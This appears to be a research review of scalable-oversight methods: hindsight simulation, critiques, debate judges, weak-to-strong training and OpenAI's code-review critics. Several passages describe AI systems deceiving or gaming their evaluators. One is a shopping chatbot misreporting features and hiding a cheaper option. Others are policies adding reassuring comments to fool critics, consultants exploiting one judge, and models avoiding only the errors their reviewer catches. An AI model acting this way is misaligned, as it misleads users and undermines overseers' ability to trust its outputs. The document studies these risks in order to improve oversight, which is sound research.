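In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained matching policies on judgments made with and without help. In the main experiment, a customer who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution asks a shopping chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of features that the customer cannot. The customer then buys one of the products or leaves.

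In the unassisted arm, an evaluator compared two such chatbots straight after the conversations. In the assisted arm, the evaluator first learned whether the purchased product met the customer's requirement. Both arms otherwise used the same starting models and training methods, with 10,000 training comparisons per task. But Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose the better chatbot, so the labels were not human judgments.

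The researchers defined true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product did not meet the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In simulation, a Llama 2 chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on immediate verdicts had an average satisfaction score of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. When it was trained on verdicts given with hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

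The team then tested two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot on 200 people, with half of them using each version.

| Measure | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

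Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one. The help changed the policy in a way that unassisted human evaluation could not detect.

The difference in true utility is more than five times its standard error if all 200 responses are treated as independent. Treating them that way overstates the precision, because the test covered only ten shopping situations and the researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance. The effect is large enough that the conclusion probably still holds for these chatbots, but its size in other situations is much less certain.

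Liang and colleagues also compared their simulated evaluator with people. In ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants, the evaluator always made the same choice as the majority. This is encouraging, but an evaluator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match all ten about 5% of the time. The chatbots in the human test were also trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model, so the result does not test whether a reward model can learn from the better labels.

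The paper includes a theorem about how much hindsight an evaluator needs. Suppose the evaluator sees $N$ steps into the future, and each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. The error in estimating how much better one policy's consequences are than another's is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards possible at a single step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit falls from 9 without hindsight to about 0.05 after 50 steps.

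The theorem covers consequences that arrive too late for the evaluator to see, but not what would have happened if the customer had chosen differently. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned just the $950 one and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it. An evaluator who learns only that the racks adjust would be satisfied, because they would not know about the cheaper dishwasher.

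The chatbot trained on immediate verdicts did worse in the same scenario, recommending a third dishwasher whose description did not specify whether the racks were adjustable. Partial hindsight was therefore an improvement, but it still allowed a different kind of deception. The researchers also tested giving evaluators the full information, which closes this gap in a simulation but would rarely be possible in practice.

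### What carries over to critiques

Critiques differ from these other kinds of help mainly in how much the rater has to take on trust. A verbatim quotation shows that a source contains certain words, and the outcome of a purchase shows whether a television has 8K resolution. A critique that reports a flaw is only a claim until the rater checks it. If the critic wrongly reports that a television lacks 8K resolution and the rater cannot see the specifications, the rater can only believe or ignore the critic.

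The distinction is not absolute, because a critique works much like new evidence if it gives the rater something to test, such as a path that gets past the `/safedir` check. Some of the help in these training runs was also hard to verify. The book raters had to accept the model's earlier summaries as accurate, which put them closer to the position of a rater who can't check a critique.

Critiques have an advantage over quotations because a critic looks for reasons to reject an output. In *WebGPT* and GopherCite, the policy selected evidence to support its own answers, and both teams suggested adding an opponent that looks for evidence against them. A critic could point out that the article about Red Bull describes a slogan, or that other studies contradict the quoted one. This is a good reason to expect critiques to catch errors that references miss, but neither team trained a policy with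 such an opponent.

A policy can also influence a critic more easily than it can influence a simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues base their method on keeping the simulation independent of the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's claims may affect whether the customer buys the television, but not whether it has 8K resolution. In the reinforcement learning experiment, a smaller and less accurate simulator still produced a positive true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger one. The chatbot could not exploit the simulator's mistakes by changing its replies.

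A critic can't work under that restriction because it has to read the output it criticises. If the critic tends to overlook flaws in code that has reassuring comments, a policy can earn higher rewards by adding such comments. The success of *RLHS* with an imperfect simulator therefore doesn't mean that an imperfect critic would be equally safe.

The shopping task was also unusually easy to learn from better labels, because the chatbot already had the correct specifications in its prompt and mostly had to stop misreporting them. Learning to avoid subtle bugs is harder if the policy can't detect them. The reward model also has less to work with than in *WebGPT* and GopherCite, where it received the references that the raters had seen. When trained on critique-assisted labels, it has to recognise flaws without the critique. Better labels might therefore remove a policy's incentive to hide known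 problems well before they teach it to avoid errors it can't detect.

The results of Wen and colleagues give a rough idea of how effective critiques would need to be. After RLHF, raters accepted between 47.9% and 70.2% of the wrong outputs. To return to the rates before RLHF, critiques would have to prevent 33% to 38% of these errors. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, critiques reduced the share of raters who missed a deliberately hidden flaw from 73% to 55%, preventing about 25% of the misses.

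By that measure, the critic from 2022 would have undone most, but not all, of the damage. The comparison mixes different tasks, and current critics are much stronger. It also assumes that the policy stays the same, although training could push the policy towards mistakes that both the rater and the critic miss.

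## Experiments with language models standing in for the raters

In some experiments, a weaker language model replaces the human rater. It judges outputs with the help of critiques or arguments from a stronger model, and researchers check its verdicts against known answers. The gap between the two models imitates the gap between a human rater and a system that knows more. Because researchers don't have to recruit and pay people, they can test many conditions and even train a new model on the judge's labels, as *RLHS* did with its simulated evaluator.

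Most of these studies measure only the weak judge's accuracy. A few train the models whose arguments it judges, and a few train another model on its labels.

### How accurately a weak judge decides

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared ways of helping a judge, using about five million calls to language models. (Scalable oversight means supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors.) The judge chose between two answers to each question, on nine tasks of 128 questions each. In debate, two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer, the right one in one run and the wrong one in another, and replied to the judge's questions. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

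Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports the same result in experiments with human judges. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because half the time the judge hears only the argument for the wrong answer.

Comparing debate with no help is more informative. On three tasks, the debaters could read and quote an article that the judge could not see. Debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B on these tasks, though judges did best when they read the article themselves. On five text tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, including mathematics and logic, debate made GPT-3.5 significantly more accurate than it was alone, had no clear effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Debate therefore seems to have helped mainly by giving judges information they lacked,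 not by exposing flaws in reasoning that was already visible to them.

Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the strong model defended the answer it would have chosen, as a policy would. The model chose correctly 84% of the time on the five text tasks. When it argued without an opponent, the judge was about as likely to accept its wrong choices as its right ones, so training on those verdicts would also reward its mistakes. With an opponent, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

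*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) has the simulation closest to critique-assisted labelling. A strong model answered a problem and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer and explained why, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge read the answer and the argument for it but no critique. Nothing was hidden from the judge in either condition. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract grid puzzles.

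| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer, without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
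| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The gains are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. More balanced guessing can raise this score without improving judgment. If 60% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything scores 0.375, while one that flips a coin scores 0.495. Such guessing can't explain these gains, because it would have increased rejections of correct answers. In the three successful pairs, those rejections stayed about the same, while the critic reduced approvals of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. The size of the effect is less certain, since a simpler prompt for the judge cut the first gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

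Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic reports. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two. With only five pairs, the researchers could not separate the effects of these conditions from those of general ability. Critiques did not significantly help CriticGPT's raters choose the working program, perhaps because that early critic was no better at the choice than they were.

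In the successful pairs, the judge's score with a critique was within three points of the critic's own score. The judge added little, so a developer could have used the critic's verdict as the label with similar accuracy. Jain and colleagues found a similar result with people and factual claims.

Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable. This is plausible if the wrongful rejections are scattered, but not if they follow a pattern, as in the recursion example. The experiment could not test either possibility because it produced labels but did not train a model on them.

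### The agent score difference

A judge can be accurate and still provide a useless training signal. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical procedure, OpenTrust, in which a strong model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer to school mathematics problems over 90% of the time, so the judge would be right equally often. But the model would earn the same reward for a lie, so training would give it no reason to remain truthful.

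The agent score difference (ASD) measures that incentive directly:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the strong model has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one in a separate run. Because the runs are separate, the two probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

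Suppose the judge believes the truthful argument with probability 0.8 and the deceptive one with probability 0.6. The difference is $\log(0.8) - \log(0.6) \approx 0.29$, so honesty is the slightly better strategy. If a critique lowers these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.2, the truthful model does slightly worse, but the difference rises to 1.25 and lying becomes a much worse strategy. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 for the truthful argument and 0.7 for the deceptive one, the difference is −0.15 and training would favour the lie. OpenTrust scores exactly zero on this measure.

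A judge can score well without being accurate. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 also give 0.29, even though the judge rates most true answers as probably false. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy too.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models arguing. Some of the stronger models had a calculator, which the judge lacked. The results use a squared-error version of the score, which avoids infinite values and has a maximum of 2.

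| Help for the judge | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| None | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no opponent | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate's advantage over no help is small and may not be reliable, since the experiment had only 100 questions. The drop under consultancy is much larger. The researchers think the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate, but part of the drop may be due to the consultants' instructions, which differed from those given to the other models. The Skywork raters could question language models in a similar way, though a person may be harder to persuade than GPT-4o-mini.

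These scores are averages, and a procedure that usually rewards honesty can still reward a rare but serious deception. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend also measuring the worst cases, because a single piece of vulnerable code could cause great harm.

### Training the debaters

The studies above prompted models to argue. Training models to argue is a harder test of the judge, because a model rewarded for persuasion can learn what the judge fails to notice. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to argue about short stories. The model first imitated debates by people and GPT-4, then debated itself and learned to make speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its side. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, was a larger model but could see only the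 passages that the debaters quoted.

On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters trained only by imitation. The team also trained consultants, which argued without an opponent. They became more persuasive as well, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story, while consultants tended to quote less and mostly repeated themselves in their second speech. The team then replaced the judge with an ordinary GPT-4o. The correlation between success with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked on one judge, much as a policy can learn to exploit one reward model.

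Opponents may therefore make a judge harder to exploit, which is encouraging for critiques. But most of the improvement in accuracy came from hearing a case for each answer, and direct rebuttal seems to have contributed little. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 72% when it scored a consultant for each side separately and the researchers combined the scores. Accuracy rose to 75% when the judge read both consultants together, and to 77% with a real debate.

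More rounds of argument didn't help either. Arnesen and colleagues found that one round worked as well as two, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Elasky and colleagues found that the whole benefit came from the critic's first message. This favors critiques, which need only one round and use less compute than a full debate. More rounds might still help on harder problems or after longer training.

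Arnesen and colleagues showed that a judge can remain useful while models learn to persuade it, at least when the models can prove their points with quotations. They did not test whether training produces more truthful answers, because they assigned each debater an answer to defend.

### Training a model on the judge's labels

Weak-to-strong training continues from the labels to a new model. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct answers, use it to label new examples, and train a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also train a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

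$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

A value of 0% means that the student is no better than the model that labelled its data, and 100% means that it is as good as it would have been if trained on correct labels.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, added assistance to this procedure. They had two copies of Qwen-14B debate whether an answer was correct, and trained Qwen-7B to judge the answer with the debate included in its input. The full method used four such judges, each given a different debate about each example, and averaged their predictions to produce the label. They then trained a Qwen-14B student on the labels. The table gives accuracy on four sets of questions.

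| Model | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model without debates | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Student trained on its labels | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Student trained on labels from one judge with debates | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Student trained on labels from four judges with different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| Strong model trained on correct answers | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

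On SciQ, a set of science questions, the full method raised the share of the gap recovered from 44% to 76%. The whole gap was only 3.4 points, so the student improved by 1.1 points.

The result on AnthropicHH, which contains human preferences between chatbot replies, means very little. All the models, including the one trained on correct answers, scored about 50%, as they would by guessing. The reported 70% recovery is 70% of a two-point gap that may be noise. This is unfortunate because AnthropicHH is the dataset whose labels are most like those used in RLHF.

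Giving a single judge a debate improved the student by at most 0.2 points. Most of the benefit appeared only with four judges. The team did not report results for four judges without debates, so the main comparison cannot separate the effect of debate from the effect of averaging. In another test, four judges that all read the same debate produced a student at most 0.2 points better than a single judge did, which suggests that averaging alone adds little. Different debates probably helped because they raised different arguments. Several independently written critiques might likewise be more useful than one critique shown to every rater, and they would also make a critic's mistakes less uniform.

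Each student only judged whether existing answers were correct and wrote none of its own, so it resembles a reward model more than a policy. The experiment is therefore modest evidence for the second step of the claim, that better labels make a better reward model, and no evidence for the third. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already used a similar design, in which a weak model read the final arguments of a debate before labelling SciQ answers for a stronger student.

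Even without debates, the students outperformed the model that had labelled their data, so a capable model does not copy every mistake in its labels, though it can still copy many. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses strong students that fit the wrong labels too closely. Training methods designed for weak labels are not a dependable substitute for better labels. One such method, which reinforces the student's own confident predictions, helped on only one of the four datasets in the experiments by Lang and colleagues.

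Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, and they did train the model that writes the answers. A weak model criticised a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model then revised it. The researchers kept a critique only if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the strong model to answer as it would have with the critique, but without seeing the critique. They report that the strong model improved over successive rounds of training.

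An experiment before any training tested how much the critiques mattered. The strong model had 16 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Condition | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Revision after a weak model's critiques | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Revision after a critique chosen for having misled the model | 83.3% | 88.0% |

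Misleading critiques removed the whole benefit on science questions, but most of it remained on instructions, perhaps because the model gained from a second try regardless of the critique's content. A condition with revision but no critique would have separated the effect of a second try from the effect of the critique.

This work shows that critiques can improve a policy when correct answers are available to filter them, but a developer who has those answers has less need for better raters. It also does not test assisted labels, because no judge used the critiques to decide which output was better.

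### What a simulated rater leaves out

Weak models do not tire or change from one critique to the next, so they do not reproduce the changes that Jain and colleagues saw as raters gained experience. They also do not reproduce the ways people over-rely on AI help. Models have their own weaknesses too. Before fine-tuning, the GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. The judges tested by Kenton and colleagues often favoured an answer because of its position, and asking them to reason before deciding tended to lower their accuracy or have no significant effect. Fine-tuning a judge on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did, can bring its average behaviour closer to people's, but an argument that misleads one may still not mislead the other.

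Hiding a text from the judge also doesn't imitate a lack of expertise well. A judge who cannot see a story may need only the right quotation to answer a question about it. The rater in the `/safedir` example can see the entire program and still miss the flaw, because they don't know what `startswith` accepts. A critique has to make them understand the problem, which is harder than supplying a missing sentence. Using a smaller model as the judge is more realistic, but Elasky and colleagues paired judges with critics from the same model family. Such models may make the same mistakes where a person would not, or the judge may be unusually good at interpreting the critic's explanations.

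The deception in these experiments is often artificial too. Researchers tell a model to defend a false answer, and it may argue badly because it was trained to be honest. A policy that has learned through RLHF to mislead raters could be much more convincing. The experiments also require known answers, which limits them to questions that somebody can already check, whereas critiques matter most for outputs that nobody can check easily.

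A failure in simulation can still be informative, even though these objections make it hard to trust a success. If a method rewards deception even when the judge is patient, the questions have clear answers, and the deceptive model is only following a prompt, there is little reason to expect it to work under harder conditions. Consultancy fails this way because its judges believe wrong answers too readily and become no more accurate as the consultants improve. Developers can rule out such a method before paying raters to try it.

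This reasoning doesn't hold if the failure comes from a weakness that people don't have. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow a debate, and gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped checking answers once it had a critique to summarise. An experienced programmer given the same critique might have run the code.

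## Why the full comparison is so rarely run

OpenAI's CriticGPT team had a working critic, experienced raters, and access to the data and methods behind ChatGPT, which put it in an unusually good position to test whether critiques lead to better policies. It didn't run that test, and its paper gives the clearest published account of why.

### The CriticGPT team's reasons

McAleese and colleagues thought comparing final policies would be ideal but expensive, though they gave no cost figure. They instead assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better policy.

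One such comparison would not be enough to determine how to balance missed bugs against false alarms. They tried four settings for the critic, and finding the best one for training would have required collecting data separately for each, which they call prohibitively expensive.

OpenAI later faced a similar choice with a tool that reviews code for engineers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wanted the tool to make the comments with the highest value of

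$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here $p$ is the chance the comment is right, $S$ is the loss a correct comment prevents, $V$ is the effort a person needs to check it, and $F$ is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose an engineer needs 15 minutes to check a comment and a false alarm does another 30 minutes' worth of damage. A comment about a bug that would waste ten hours is worth showing if it has more than a 7% chance of being right, while a comment about a flaw that would waste 20 minutes needs a 90% chance.

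A company that uses a critic for code review can estimate these costs from its engineers' time. When a critic assists labelling, a false alarm does harm mainly through its effect on the policy, which nobody can measure reliably without training policies. The team would therefore have needed the results of the expensive experiment to choose the best critic for it.

McAleese and colleagues also note that few long-term studies of oversight in production track raters' productivity and the quality of the final policy. A short study could be misleading, because the benefit of assistance can fade as raters gain experience. Jain and colleagues observed this in their fact-checking experiments and suggest that raters may need different kinds of help as they improve, including AI that teaches them to judge better.

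### What the labels would cost

The CriticGPT raters took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of one answer. At that rate, one arm of an experiment with 10,000 items would take about 8,300 hours, or four to five years of full-time work for one person.

The figure of 10,000 is an assumption that lies between two earlier figures. The reward models of Gao and colleagues were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, and InstructGPT's reward model was trained on data from 33,000 prompts. The 50 minutes may also be too long, because choosing between two outputs can be quicker than writing a full review. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the time per item. Its last column covers five arms, one unassisted and one for each of the four critic settings.

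| Time per item | Where the time comes from | One arm | Two arms | Five arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | Median for a written critique of code | 8,300 hours | 16,700 hours | 41,700 hours |
| 20 minutes | Time limit in the CriticGPT team's test with pairs of programs | 3,300 hours | 6,700 hours | 16,700 hours |
| 10 minutes | Average for a *WebGPT* comparison | 1,700 hours | 3,300 hours | 8,300 hours |
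| 5 minutes | Longest labelling time in the Skywork project | 800 hours | 1,700 hours | 4,200 hours |

If rater time costs $50 an hour, two arms would cost about $830,000 at 50 minutes per item and $170,000 at 10 minutes. The 10-minute version would be less informative because raters would have less time to confirm subtle errors.

Most university groups could not afford the expensive versions of the comparison, but a company that trains frontier models could. The *WebGPT* comparisons took about 3,600 hours in 2021, slightly more than both arms would need at 10 minutes per item. A company that already buys unassisted labels could also reuse them for one arm, as long as similar raters then judged the same outputs with critiques.

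Training small policies is a less serious obstacle. To compare CriticGPT more fairly with ChatGPT as a critic, McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy on a subset of ChatGPT's data. More recently, Li and colleagues trained several versions of a 4-billion-parameter policy, each against a different reward model. The policy initially scored 84.8% on a test of following instructions. Its score rose to 87.1% after training with their critique-writing reward model, but fell to 83.7% after training with one that had learned without human critiques.

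Neither project collected a second set of labels from raters with AI help. Small policies may also be poorly suited to this experiment, because they make many mistakes that raters can spot unaided. Critiques help more when the policy is good enough that its errors are subtle, and skilled raters take longer to judge those errors.

The CriticGPT team's concern about expense is documented and reasonable, but cost alone doesn't explain why no large laboratory has since published even a modest version of the full comparison.

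### Private data, chance and missing answers

Laboratories keep most of their training data private. McAleese and colleagues did not release their dataset because they had worked with data used to train the production version of ChatGPT. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 and o4-mini models, gives OpenAI zero for disclosure of where it gets new human-generated data, what instructions it gives the people who produce it, and how it pays and protects them. OpenAI also scores zero for describing its data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. These scores measure disclosure, not data quality. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, technical reports often explain choices about raters only partly or not at all.

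Privacy may partly explain why the comparison is so rarely run, though this is an inference. It can't be the full explanation, because outsiders can collect their own labels, as the Skywork team did. Privacy better explains why outsiders wouldn't know about a comparison that a laboratory had already run. A company might withhold a negative result, or a positive one that gave it an advantage, but there is no public evidence that either has happened.

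Random variation between training runs may be another reason, although McAleese and colleagues do not mention it. Two runs on the same labels can produce different policies, so a convincing test would need several runs per arm. If critiques change only a small share of labels, their effect on the policy could be smaller than this ordinary variation. The extra runs would increase computing costs but not labelling costs, since every run in an arm could use the same labels.

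Researchers have documented the lack of reliable answers, although no team has named it as its reason for skipping the comparison. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced software engineers hired to evaluate the review tool's comments found it hard to judge whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own. Even with her own old code, she sometimes thought a comment was wrong and learned only after an hour of investigation that it was right. Jain and colleagues expect the problem to grow. If AI judgments become impossible to tell apart from those of experts, researchers may need new ways to establish the correct answers.

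Test suites solve this problem for some programs, as they did in the CriticGPT team's test with pairs of programs. But a developer can also use a test suite that checks a policy's programs to reward the policy directly, so the comparison is easiest to score on tasks where developers least need human labels.

### Rewards that depend less on raters

Developers have documented a move towards rewards from programs or other models. For code generation, Trębacz and colleagues write that they rely on automated checks during training. These checks are designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms than an engineer would tolerate. They can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to infer what the developer wanted.

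OpenAI keeps these checks separate from the tool that reviews engineers' code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a policy trained too hard to pass a checker's review could learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which would make the same checker less useful for reviewing it. The balance between missed bugs and false alarms that suits training is therefore unlikely to suit engineers as well.

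Language models also act as graders. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that in some reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, language models read transcripts and produced scores that influenced the reward. OpenAI's guide to *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a service for adapting its reasoning models, describes a similar arrangement. The customer supplies a grader, and the service samples several responses to each prompt, uses the grader to give each one a numerical score, and updates the model. Raters do not compare outputs at any step.

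Human preferences are still used, however. In March 2026, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI described reward models trained on millions of human judgments as the predominant mechanism in RLHF (*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*). They don't give the share of the total reward that comes from such models, so the size of the shift away from human preferences is unknown. Most of this evidence also concerns one company.

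The shift has plausibly reduced interest in the full comparison, though this is an inference. If human labels determine only part of the reward, improving them should bring a smaller gain, and a laboratory has less reason to spend thousands of hours measuring it. This may explain the lack of published tests since 2024 better than cost does, because the laboratories most able to pay for the experiment have also had the best alternatives.

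### What is known about production use

In its announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024), OpenAI said it was "beginning the work to integrate" similar critics into its labelling. It planned to give raters explicit AI help and to expand the work. OpenAI does not appear to have published results, so it is unclear how many labels the critics affected, if any.

Eighteen months later, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had influenced their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They were explaining why OpenAI needed a different tool for code review, so the remark doesn't show that the labelling plan failed. CriticGPT had worked on short pieces of code, but engineers needed a reviewer that could read a whole codebase and run programs.

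The newer tool is the clearest disclosed example of OpenAI using AI critiques to help people judge AI output at scale. It checks every pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) within the company, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The tool comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a change.

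A changed line of code does not prove that the comment identified a real bug. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes later need bug fixes, which would be stronger evidence, but they give no figures or control group. Trębacz has seen people start to rely on the tool as a guarantee that code is safe. The same model writes and reviews the code, so it might learn to avoid only the mistakes its reviewer catches. OpenAI monitors this risk by comparing how often the reviewer finds useful problems in code written by people and by Codex. It had seen no meaningful weakening by December 2025, though Trębacz and colleagues say that no clean direct measurement exists.

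In this use, an engineer decides whether to change a program, whereas in assisted labelling a person decides which of two outputs should earn a higher reward. The two could become more closely connected because, as Trębacz mentioned, engineers' reactions offer extra training signals for recursive reward modeling, the older plan in which AI helps people supervise other AI. Neither she nor her colleagues report training a policy on those reactions.

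Such data could make labels much cheaper. The tool handles 100,000 external pull requests in a day, ten times the number of items in the 10,000-item experiment. But engineers choose which comments to attend to, and a quick reaction may be less accurate than a careful label. Every internal pull request gets a review, so there is also no obvious unassisted group for comparison.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there is "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using "such scalable oversight protocols" in production. They said this in passing while reviewing related work and did not present a survey of laboratories' practices. OpenAI's code reviewer may be a counterexample, depending on how scalable oversight is defined. Trębacz presented it as scalable oversight in practice, and it does help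 people check the work of a capable AI. If the term covers only methods that help raters produce training labels, the code reviewer doesn't contradict the claim, and OpenAI's 2024 announcement describes only the start of such work. Laboratories also disclose so little about labelling that the absence of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody uses these methods.

### Does AI-only labelling make the question obsolete?

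Developers have good reason to drop the human rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* cites early studies in which AI feedback matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks at a much lower cost. According to Jain and colleagues, the default trajectory leads to AI alone consistently outperforming teams of people and AI. If that happens, they see little reason to keep people in most decisions. Developers would then gain more by improving the AI judge than by helping a less accurate person use its critiques.

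The amount of AI output strengthens this case. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume could overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand the output. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. A method that takes 50 minutes of a person's time per item can cover only a tiny sample of such work.

But an AI grader still needs a standard for what counts as good. Sodhi and colleagues point out that developers usually calibrate language-model judges against only a small set of human preferences. Reward models learn from far more human data, so they can pick up raters' mistakes as well as their knowledge.

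The team trained a language model to write rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, to find out what OpenAI's reward models had learned. A second language model used each rubric to judge pairs of answers, and the first earned a higher reward when those judgments matched the reward model's. The rubric for one reward model, trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, favoured confident answers that accepted the user's premise and gave high weight to concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. A rubric for another reward model, trained on experts' preferences, gave more weight to accuracy and following instructions.

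The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the two groups also saw different prompts and answers. The rubrics for the first group agreed with its reward model only about 76% of the time, so they describe what it rewards imperfectly. Still, they suggest that a reward model trained on a very large dataset can learn raters' preference for answers that look helpful. Critiques might help by drawing raters' attention to inaccuracies.

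Other cases call for a different solution. Sodhi and colleagues found that a reward model for web pages preferred a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons were broken. Raters had judged the pages on appearance, so a critique about the buttons might not have changed their choices. A separate test that clicks every button would address the problem more directly, in line with the team's proposal to add a signal for functionality.

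People can also do more than choose between two outputs. Li and colleagues kept the same 60,000 labelled pairs and varied the number that came with human critiques from zero to 12,000. With more critiques, the reward model consistently scored better on benchmarks and wrote better critiques itself, so the human critiques added information that the labels did not contain. In the Skywork experiment, curation by AI alone added almost nothing, which also suggests that people were useful, though stronger AI judges may have narrowed the gap since then.

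Human judges can be needed for reasons other than accuracy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that some questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy, call for judges with the authority to represent the public. An AI grader would lack that authority even if it were more accurate. Critiques may also be unsuitable for these questions, because a critic that changes the judges' verdicts could undermine the independence that gives those verdicts their authority.

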